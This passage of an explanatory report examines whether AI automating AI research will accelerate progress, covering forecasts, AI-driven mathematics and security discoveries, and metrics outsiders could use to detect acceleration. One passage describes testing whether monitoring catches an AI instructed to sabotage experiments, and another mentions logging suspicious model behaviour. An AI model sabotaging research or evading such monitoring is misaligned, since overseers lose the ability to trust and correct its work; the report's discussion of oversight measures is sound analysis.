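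Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the trend people expected. The size of British warships shows several jumps relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbolic one, in which growth keeps accelerating towards a date at which size would become infinite. Christiano expects AI progress to accelerate in roughly this way, so he could regard an advance as on trend when someone who expected exponential growth would call it a jump. The choice of measure matters too, since nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear leap in explosive power per dollar.

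World output is the measure that best supports Christiano's view that the change would be gradual. AI Impacts checked whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases were before 3000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution counts as gradual by this test. But none of the changes since 3000 BC involved a technology that could do research by itself.

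The study has little direct evidence about AI. It found no discontinuity of more than ten years in computer chess or image recognition, but these were its only two AI trends, and the image recognition data covered just three annual contests. The full set of 38 trends may be more useful. The rate of growth changed sharply in 15 of them, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A jump may therefore be the first sign of a faster trend. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

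### Public releases and internal models

Outsiders see most AI progress only when a company releases a model. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 15 points a year on some index, and it releases its best one every four months. The public sees steps of five points. If the company skips one release, the next step is ten points, although its internal models are improving at the same rate as before. Christiano similarly said in the debate that arbitrary decisions about release dates would determine the size of the steps.

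Companies may also keep their best models to themselves. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract, however, reports that 17 of the 25 expected such models to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

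The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Serving customers also uses chips that a company could use for its own research. But companies need revenue and have to impress investors. Some participants expected companies to compromise by selling weaker versions and keeping the full models for themselves.

### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored about 161 on the company's capability index. Claude Opus 4.6, announced two months earlier, had scored about 153. At the earlier pace of roughly 15.5 points a year, that gain of about eight points would have taken about six months.

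Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of trend by AI Impacts' method. A ten-year discontinuity would require a jump of 155 points, nearly twenty times as large as Mythos Preview's. Because AI already improves so quickly, a jump could matter a great deal and still fall far below the thresholds in the historical study.

Anthropic's estimate of the new pace depended on when it assumed the faster trend began. If the trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the pace rose 1.9-fold, to about 29 points a year. If it began with Opus 4.6, the pace rose 4.3-fold, to 67 points a year. The second estimate depends heavily on a single model, and METR's October assessment agrees with the first.

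The jump may have happened simply because Anthropic used more computing power for the larger Mythos family. Greenblatt guessed that more or better pre-training caused much of the gain. Such a jump could be a one-time step. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend line, as one might expect of a model from the smaller family.

However, Greenblatt roughly guesses that the training run used 10²⁷ calculations, which is about what one would expect from the long-term growth of training compute. The run may still have been unusually large for Anthropic. Anthropic credited human research and said that AI had not contributed significantly to the advances the company could identify, but it kept the details secret.

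If the jump came from chips or human ideas, it was not a case of AI accelerating its own development, though it could still have helped start a faster trend. METR later estimated that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, but that estimate applies to October, when staff had already been using Mythos-class models for months.

### What the forecasts date

Forecasts of advanced AI range from 2027 to 2040, partly because they date different events.

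| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence | during 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | superintelligence | about mid-2031 |
| Jack Clark | AI research with no human involvement | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| METR | AI automates over 99% of AI research | 2032 (median) |
| Ege Erdil | full automation | 2040 (median) |

*AI 2027* and its successor, the AI Futures Model, end with rapid progress because research speeds up again when AI that has already automated coding also becomes better than people at choosing experiments. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, points out that one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can shift the full automation of coding from 2049 to 2028.

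Kwa's model has eight parameters and is deliberately conservative. AI never automates all the work, and the tasks left to people limit how much AI can raise labour productivity, as in Amdahl's law. The automated share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute increases. If effective compute is repeatedly multiplied by the same factor, the share rises from 50 per cent to 73, 88, 95, 98 and then 99.3 per cent.

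In the middle of Kwa's range, each of these steps takes a 17-fold increase in effective compute. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year at first and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and a step takes about 13 months. If AI had automated 37.5 per cent of the work at the start of 2026, which is also the middle of Kwa's range, it would reach 99 per cent in late 2031 at that pace. The full simulations also account for automation speeding up software progress, new ideas becoming harder to find, and slower growth in chips after 2029. Their median date for reaching 99 per cent is in 2032, although the note gives both the middle and the end of that year.

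The same rough calculation puts automation at about 55 per cent in October 2026, with a labour uplift of 2.2. If Anthropic's actual uplift was about 10, as Cotra estimates, the company had automated about 90 per cent of the work by then, a level the calculation predicts for the start of 2029. If the uplift was closer to 2, the bottom of the plausible range, Anthropic's progress roughly matched the calculation.

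Kwa's model does not include superhuman research judgement, so it forecasts when automation will arrive but not how fast progress would be afterwards. It also cannot settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because it rules out a jump in ability by assuming that automation increases smoothly with effective compute. The model Davidson built at Open Philanthropy makes the same assumption.

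Clark and Erdil's forecasts are personal judgements. Clark made his in May 2026, and Erdil gave his in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil also put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Clark's 60 per cent has the same deadline, but part of the gap arises because they were forecasting different things. Erdil's figure is for an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert, while Clark's requires only that AI can do AI research without people.

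### What AI researchers expect

Most of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to take over research gradually. Seventeen described a similar path, from coding assistants to agents that handle parts of a project, then to systems that carry out whole projects. One researcher at a frontier company criticised the "all or nothing" idea that somebody will one day try self-improvement and get it working.

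The interview participants disagreed about whether anything blocks this path. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought that incremental improvements would be enough. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

These numbers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed were not a random sample. Many participants probably had an unusual interest in the question, because Field's team found seven of them through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude classified the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews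 took place in August and September 2025, before Mythos Preview and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The split between companies and universities is harder to interpret. Company researchers see stronger models earlier and have seen past objections proved wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have a financial incentive to exaggerate. Several academics said that their field rewards scepticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion could harm a career.

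## How far faster AI research would speed up other sciences

AI systems that can do most AI research will probably be able to do much of the thinking in other sciences too. How much faster each science would move depends largely on how long its researchers have to wait for physical processes. A mathematician can settle a question entirely on a computer, but a doctor who wants to know whether a drug slows a lung disease has to give it to patients and see what happens to their lungs.

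| Field | What researchers wait for | Rough length of a wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | a computer to check the proof | hours to days |
| Software security | a program to run, and perhaps crash | seconds to hours |
| AI research | experiments and training runs | minutes to months |
| Protein design | a laboratory to make and test the protein | days to weeks |
| Medicine | patients to respond to treatment | months to years |

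Extra research labour speeds up the work between these waits. It can also reduce the number of waits if researchers choose better experiments, but it does little to shorten each one.

### Mathematics

In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found published solutions. Thirteen months later, a mathematician working with AI released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

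The first major result came in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the main conjecture about a problem from 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time Bloom signed the companion paper. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result the first produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself (quoted in Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans*, 2026).

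In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning they sometimes predict infinite speed. Scientific American reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method he and a colleague were using. OpenAI denies this.

On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI listed 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of all the problems tried. Each result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole search cost between $400,000 and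 $4 million.

One result in that release, which probably took far more computing, was about the Riemann zeta function. The places where this function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter here lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is that they all lie on the centre line, at ½. The October proof showed that none lies to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). If *x* is 10¹⁶, the error is at most about 10¹⁴. The full hypothesis would reduce that limit to about 10⁸.

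On 18 October, OpenAI obtained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. The conjecture implies that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Human mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019 (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*), and the AI proof covers every dimension. The AI proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn around. People had proved that conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025.

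Another series of results improved on the fast Fourier transform, a standard method of splitting a signal into its frequencies. The method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points. OpenAI published an algorithm that needs very slightly fewer, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On 24 November, the company proved that the fewest steps possible in the standard model for these calculations is about *n* times the square root of log *n*, as Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026). For a million data points, log *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. But the formulas leave out constant factors, so the new method could still be slower in practice.

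On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, and experts had confirmed it by the next day.

### How checking became fast

Mathematicians used to need years to check a difficult proof. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a computer check confirmed it in November 2026.

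The usual tool for such checks is Lean, a programming language for proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be so tedious that mathematicians seldom did it. AI systems were still bad at it in May 2026, when Meta published error-filled translations of 26 textbooks. In early September, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

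A proof in Lean can still mislead people if it proves the wrong statement. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out for Alpöge's proof. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the proof's 17 million lines matched that statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

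Many other results have had less scrutiny. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the results in the October release had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs within four days and repaired fourteen others, which is normal in research mathematics.

Checking a proof is now faster than getting humans to understand it. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explaining the proof, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says this draft reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses but does not yet prove any of them outright. A Lean version of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, more than 200 times shorter than the original.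 OpenAI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, calls its own AI-written manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

AI systems may not have to wait for those groups. In the October release, a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other results from the same release. If AI systems can build on theorems that no person yet understands, mathematics can keep advancing as fast as they can prove new results. Without formal checks, though, a mistake in one proof could spread to every result that depends on it.

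Faster mathematics also does not guarantee faster technology. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the October theorem about the zeta function. An OpenAI system disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard certain computing problems are, but 杨 notes that researchers still have to find the faster algorithms this makes possible and turn them into useful programs.

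### METR's count of discoveries

In August 2026, METR published *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, which compares rates of public discovery before and after the start of that year. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in software security. People reported 9 security flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in all of 2025, and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. At those rates, the 2026 total would be about eight times the 2025 total for cURL and about eleven times for OpenSSL. The number of cURL flaws rated above low severity also rose, from 2 to 14.

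These counts measure how many flaws people find, which is only loosely related to how many flaws attackers exploit. One company that tracks both found that reported flaws rose by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, but flaws known to be exploited rose by only 10 per cent. The number exploited may catch up, because attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public.

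METR thought AI was probably speeding up mathematics, though the effect was hard to measure. AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists, one of them by finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. METR called this weak evidence. That assessment is now out of date, because it predates the Navier–Stokes proof, the October release and the Riemann proof.

Counting papers would give a less reliable answer. Submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled between January and July. But Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that papers contained no more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that theorems had no fewer errors. Output per author had risen since late 2022, mostly because teams had grown.

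METR tracked seven measures of progress in practical algorithms and found no clear acceleration. In one of them, the chess program Stockfish, run on fixed hardware, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, but they accounted for little of the total progress.

If a field's speedup depended only on its contact with the physical world, algorithms should have sped up about as much as security, because researchers can test an algorithm on a computer, often within minutes. One of METR's possible explanations for the gap is money. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws, and nobody has spent anything comparable on the chess engine Stockfish. AI may also be worse at improving algorithms, or companies may be keeping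 their best algorithms secret.

Secrecy would explain why METR later found faster progress inside Anthropic than in its public series, but not the Stockfish result, since Stockfish's developers work in the open. The seven measures are also old and much studied, so the remaining improvements may be unusually hard to find.

### Biology and medicine

Biologists can already do some of their work as fast as mathematicians do theirs. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of AI agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The data showed the effects of disrupting particular genes, and the agents combined them with published papers to suggest biological mechanisms. The data came from earlier experiments, and scientists will need new experiments to test the suggestions.

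Protein design involves a short wait. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About one design in nine bound to its target, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, published by UA.News that month.

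That is a useful success rate because laboratories can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, a batch of 20 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one that binds. In practice, some targets are harder than others, so a batch for a difficult target could fail completely. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, which has to reach the right part of the body, help the patient and not do too much harm.

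Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how long the later steps of drug development take. In September 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if everything goes well. More intelligence cannot shorten the time needed to see whether a treatment is working against a disease that progresses slowly.

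Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall from twelve years to eight, so the drug would arrive only one and a half times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from faster testing.

AI might make medicine advance much faster by greatly increasing the number of new drugs, even though each one would take almost as long to develop as before. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI doubled the success rate by choosing better candidates, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Companies could also run more trials at once if they could find enough money, doctors and patients.

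Slow testing holds back some uses of biology more than others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. The physical delays that limit AI's benefits could therefore slow defenders more than attackers.

### Sciences that speed each other up

Progress in one field can help another. Better software helps engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips let AI developers run more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the economists' growth equation to a network of research sectors that help each other in this way.

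Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

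A small example, much simpler than their model, shows why the connections matter. Suppose that every 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.8 per cent, after allowing for harder ideas. The gains shrink each time, from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64, and software alone cannot sustain an acceleration. Now suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software also improves chips by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in chips improves software by 0.5 per cent. The total return to software is then:

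0.8 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.05

Each round of gains is now larger than the last, although neither sector would have produced this result alone. Spending more on research can have the same effect. If chips did not improve, but the income from better software paid for enough research to add another 0.25 per cent, the total would again be 1.05.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 per cent of research in other sectors automated, simulated output became infinite (a singularity) within six years.

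The simulation assumes this automation and does not predict when it will happen. The effect of automating 5 per cent of the work depends on how well AI labour can substitute for everything else. If the other 95 per cent has to take as long as before, a research project becomes only about 5 per cent faster, however good the AI is. With an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, research output grows without limit as labour is added to the automated 5 per cent. A thousand times as much labour raises output by 41 per cent, and a million times as much doubles it.

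Davidson and colleagues find that automation overcomes bottlenecks if it is fast enough. This is plausible for work done on computers, where AI has taken over new tasks within months. It is much less certain for laboratory work and clinical trials, which need equipment and patients as well as intelligence.

The economic loop also takes time. A company has to sell something before it can spend the income on research, and a larger budget may pay for ten trials without making any of them shorter. By Ord's theorem, a literal singularity is impossible unless the time for each turn of the loop shrinks towards zero. If building a chip factory always takes at least a year, any turn that depends on a new factory will also take at least a year. The six-year date is therefore best read as a sign that growth in the model becomes extremely fast, and it is weak evidence of when real-world growth would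 reach a limit.

### The case for slow adoption

Some writers expect AI to carry progress quickly from one field to the next. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues from AI's success in fields with checkable answers that AI research will be automated too, and that this would lead to AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030.

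Even if he is right about expertise, the best drug researchers still have to run trials. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from getting people to adopt them. A new model can appear in months, but a hospital has to learn where it fails, retrain staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators before doctors can rely on it.

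Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers learn how well a product works only by using it in the real world, and that safety limits how quickly they can do so. For example, a self-driving car company cannot responsibly put a million cars on the road to collect data on how often they crash.

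Chan and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

The argument is strongest for medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people, and weaker for research done on computers. OpenAI's researchers took up AI agents within about six months, without having to rebuild their facilities. 80,000 Hours adds that AI workers could take over existing jobs and so spread faster than earlier technologies, which people had to learn to use. A company might be able to give an AI system the same instructions as a new employee, but it would still have to trust the system enough to let it act.

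The two sides also measure progress differently, with one counting discoveries and the other looking at what people can buy. If a laboratory found a thousand promising materials in a year but manufacturers adopted only one, discoveries would rise sharply while the products on sale would barely change.

### Robots and simulations

80,000 Hours expects research on computers to speed up first and then run into physical limits. The shortage of physical labour would then make robotics the most profitable activity in the world, and companies would invest heavily in robots to end the shortage. If the car industry converted its factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, it might produce 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year.

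Robots that can build more robots would create another feedback loop. 80,000 Hours cites a model from Epoch AI in which a general-purpose robot that costs less than $10,000 leads to economic growth of 30 per cent a year, enough to double output about every two years and eight months. No country has sustained growth nearly that fast, but the software loop could be far faster still. 80,000 Hours suggests that the physical loops may take five to twenty years to transform the economy.

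The robots needed for laboratory work do not exist yet. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Laboratory work requires finer skills, though a laboratory can arrange its equipment to suit a robot.

Robots would help most where there are too few people to do the lab work. They could run experiments all night, repeat them exactly and test thousands of protein designs at once. They would help least when the process being studied is itself slow, such as cell division that takes a day or a patient's recovery that takes a year.

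Simulation could avoid some of those delays, because a computer can run a model of a cell faster than the cell grows. But the model has to be accurate, which usually requires experiments. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. No comparable dataset exists for most of what happens inside a human body. Robots could help collect one, so a slow period of measurement might come before a much faster period of simulated research.

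A good simulation could also make trials smaller by ruling out drugs that are likely to fail. It could replace a trial only if regulators accepted its results as evidence, and they would probably first want to see many of its predictions come true in real patients.

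## How outsiders could notice an acceleration in time

METR could count new theorems and security flaws because people publish them, but AI companies keep most of their research private. Their staff often use a new model before customers do, and the records of how much it helped stay inside the company. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that outsiders depend on the patchy data companies choose to release.

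Outside measurement is slow. Anthropic's models began to improve faster around October 2025, but METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled did not appear until November 2026, thirteen months later. In the example where progress becomes ten times as fast over 17 months, a warning with the same delay would come only about four months before that point.

The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. Measurement is already getting harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which bases this conclusion on METR's tests of public models.

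A government that wanted earlier notice would need recent figures on companies' internal models as well as their public ones. Each company would have to use the same method every time, or a change of method could look like a change in the pace of progress. The figures would also have to separate AI's contribution from that of new chips and new staff. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for measuring automation and recommend using several together, since each can mislead. Many of the metrics detect automation only after it has happened.

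### The share of research done by AI

Companies already publish some figures on the share of work done by AI, such as Anthropic's for work that AI does with only high-level supervision. A rising share is an early sign that the human part of research is shrinking, but it is a poor guide to the pace of research. Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall speed, so automating the last few percentage points can speed up research more than automating all the rest.

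A government would learn more from the hours people still spend on each project. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, which could show whether researchers are spending less time on coding and analysis and more on instructing AI systems and checking their work. Only the company could collect this data. The software would miss time spent thinking away from a computer, and staff may not want their employer to watch their screens.

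AISI writes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. To find out whether that is changing, a company could survey its staff whenever it approves a large training run or divides computing power among teams. It could ask, for example, whether they adopted an AI system's recommendation without much change. The answers could reveal a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues rate them as highly sensitive. They also warn that researchers might understate AI's role to protect their own reputations.

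A rising share is more worrying if people are also missing more of AI's mistakes. Companies can record how many defects in AI-written code they find only after the code is in use. They can also tell an AI system to sabotage an experiment in a sealed-off copy of their research environment, and see how often their monitoring catches the sabotage. This tests the monitoring but can't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without instructions.

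### Algorithmic efficiency

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* advises companies to track the pace of software progress as an early warning. The computing power needed to reach a fixed benchmark score measures that pace more directly than the share of work done by AI.

But efficiency can also improve because training runs get bigger. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older network design, in small training runs. It was 26 times as efficient in runs that used 30 times as much computing power, although neither design had changed. A company that scales up quickly could therefore seem to be doing better research when it is only using an existing design at a larger scale.

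Efficiency figures can also keep improving when the best performance has stalled. For example, reaching 50 per cent on a test might become much cheaper every year while the best score anyone can get stays at 75 per cent.

Outsiders can estimate the efficiency of public models only if they know how much computing power went into training, and many leading companies stopped disclosing this in 2024. A company can make much better estimates from its own records. Even if its method gets the level of efficiency wrong, repeating the same method every few months could reveal a change in the trend.

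### Staff, experiments and AI labour

As AI takes over research, companies will probably spend more on computing power relative to staff. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the percentage of all R&D spending that goes to computing power. This is one of the easiest metrics to collect because accounting departments already have the numbers, but it is not enough on its own.

| | Staff | Experiments and training | AI labour | Computing share |
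|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $4 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | 60% |
| More AI labour | $4 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | 73% |
| More experiments | $4 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 73% |

AI labour here means the cost of running the AI systems that do research. The share rises to 73 per cent in both cases, but only in the second row has the company handed much more work to AI.

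To tell automation from general business growth, a government would need to know what a company's chips were doing. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies label each computing job as training, experiments, internal use of AI or serving customers. If internal use grows much faster than customer use, the cause is probably automation. However, the cost of running AI falls so quickly that a company could double its AI labour without spending more on it.

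Staff numbers are easier for outsiders to follow, through sites such as LinkedIn, but they may give no warning. People become more valuable while only they can do the remaining tasks, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it needs hardly any researchers.

How a company divides its computing power is among its most sensitive commercial information. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect this information confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect each company's information but could hide an acceleration at a single company.

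### The gap between internal and public models

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported. The company calls it Model 2 and plans to use it only internally.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. The gap was much wider on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that came up in Anthropic's own work. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. A government that saw only the general index could have missed most of the improvement in the ability that matters for speeding up AI research.

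A growing gap is an early sign that a company has better research tools than its public products suggest. But the gap can also grow because the company holds back a model that is too specialised to sell, too expensive to run or too dangerous. Faster progress also widens the gap, even if the release delay stays the same. If a company always releases models four months after its staff get them, the public will be about five index points behind when progress runs at 15 points a year, and almost ten points behind when it runs at 29.

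Only the company can measure this gap. Outside testers usually see a model shortly before its public release, when staff may have been using it for some time, and they rely heavily on the developer for information. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all of which Anthropic supplied. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. Anthropic could edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

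### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company plans to have as its models become more capable, commits it to watching for an acceleration. Its record in 2026 shows how hard this commitment is to apply. Chan and colleagues quote an earlier version of the policy, which set the threshold at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

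Anthropic later reworded this, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold among the changes to the policy. As Cotra summarises the version in effect since July, it has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating R&D, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

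The fastest sustained pace in a period can't be slower than the average, so if both versions refer to roughly the same years, the new threshold is at least as hard to reach as the old one. But the new threshold also covers an acceleration that Anthropic only expects, which could trigger it sooner.

Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says it is mainly concerned about an "effective scaleup" of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If this refers to effective compute, which grows about 13-fold a year in Kwa's model, the range corresponds to roughly three to nine years of progress in one year. Doubling the pace would give only 169-fold growth in a year.

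In August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Mowshowitz reports that by late September, the company estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, which US companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of two.

That same week, METR published its conclusion that the crossing might have happened months earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, giving a personal view rather than METR's, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.

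These judgements are closer than they sound, because nobody can measure the pace accurately enough to decide between them. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration includes values on both sides of the threshold. Putting the earlier pace at 14 index points a year instead of 15 would move the central estimate from just below two to just above it.

The second part of the definition is also open to dispute. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which would easily meet the "plausibly" standard, but a company that accepted Tadepalli's objection about experiment compute could reasonably hesitate to agree.

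Anthropic resolves these doubts itself. It wrote the threshold, holds the data, and could redact non-public information from METR's review. It also has a reason to want a later date, because it plans to finish several difficult safeguards by the time it reaches the threshold. One is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to finishing all the safeguards. When the evidence fits both 1.9 and 2.1, even honest staff may lean towards the figure that gives them more time.

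Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company crosses one of its own thresholds in a way that seems harmless, it will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds don't cover. If he is right, a threshold shows roughly what worries a company, but outsiders shouldn't rely on it as a warning.

Outside review helped but had limits. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI automates all of the research. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected that conclusion on the company's evidence alone. Evidence that appears after release comes too late to warn anyone about a model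 that staff are already using.

Anthropic did let METR publish conclusions less favourable than its own, and some secrecy is justified. Anthropic told METR that the redacted evidence could help other developers. If so, publishing all of it could speed up the AI research that outsiders want to monitor. That risk is a good reason to show the data to a government in confidence instead of publishing it, but it hardly justifies withholding it from everyone.

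### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

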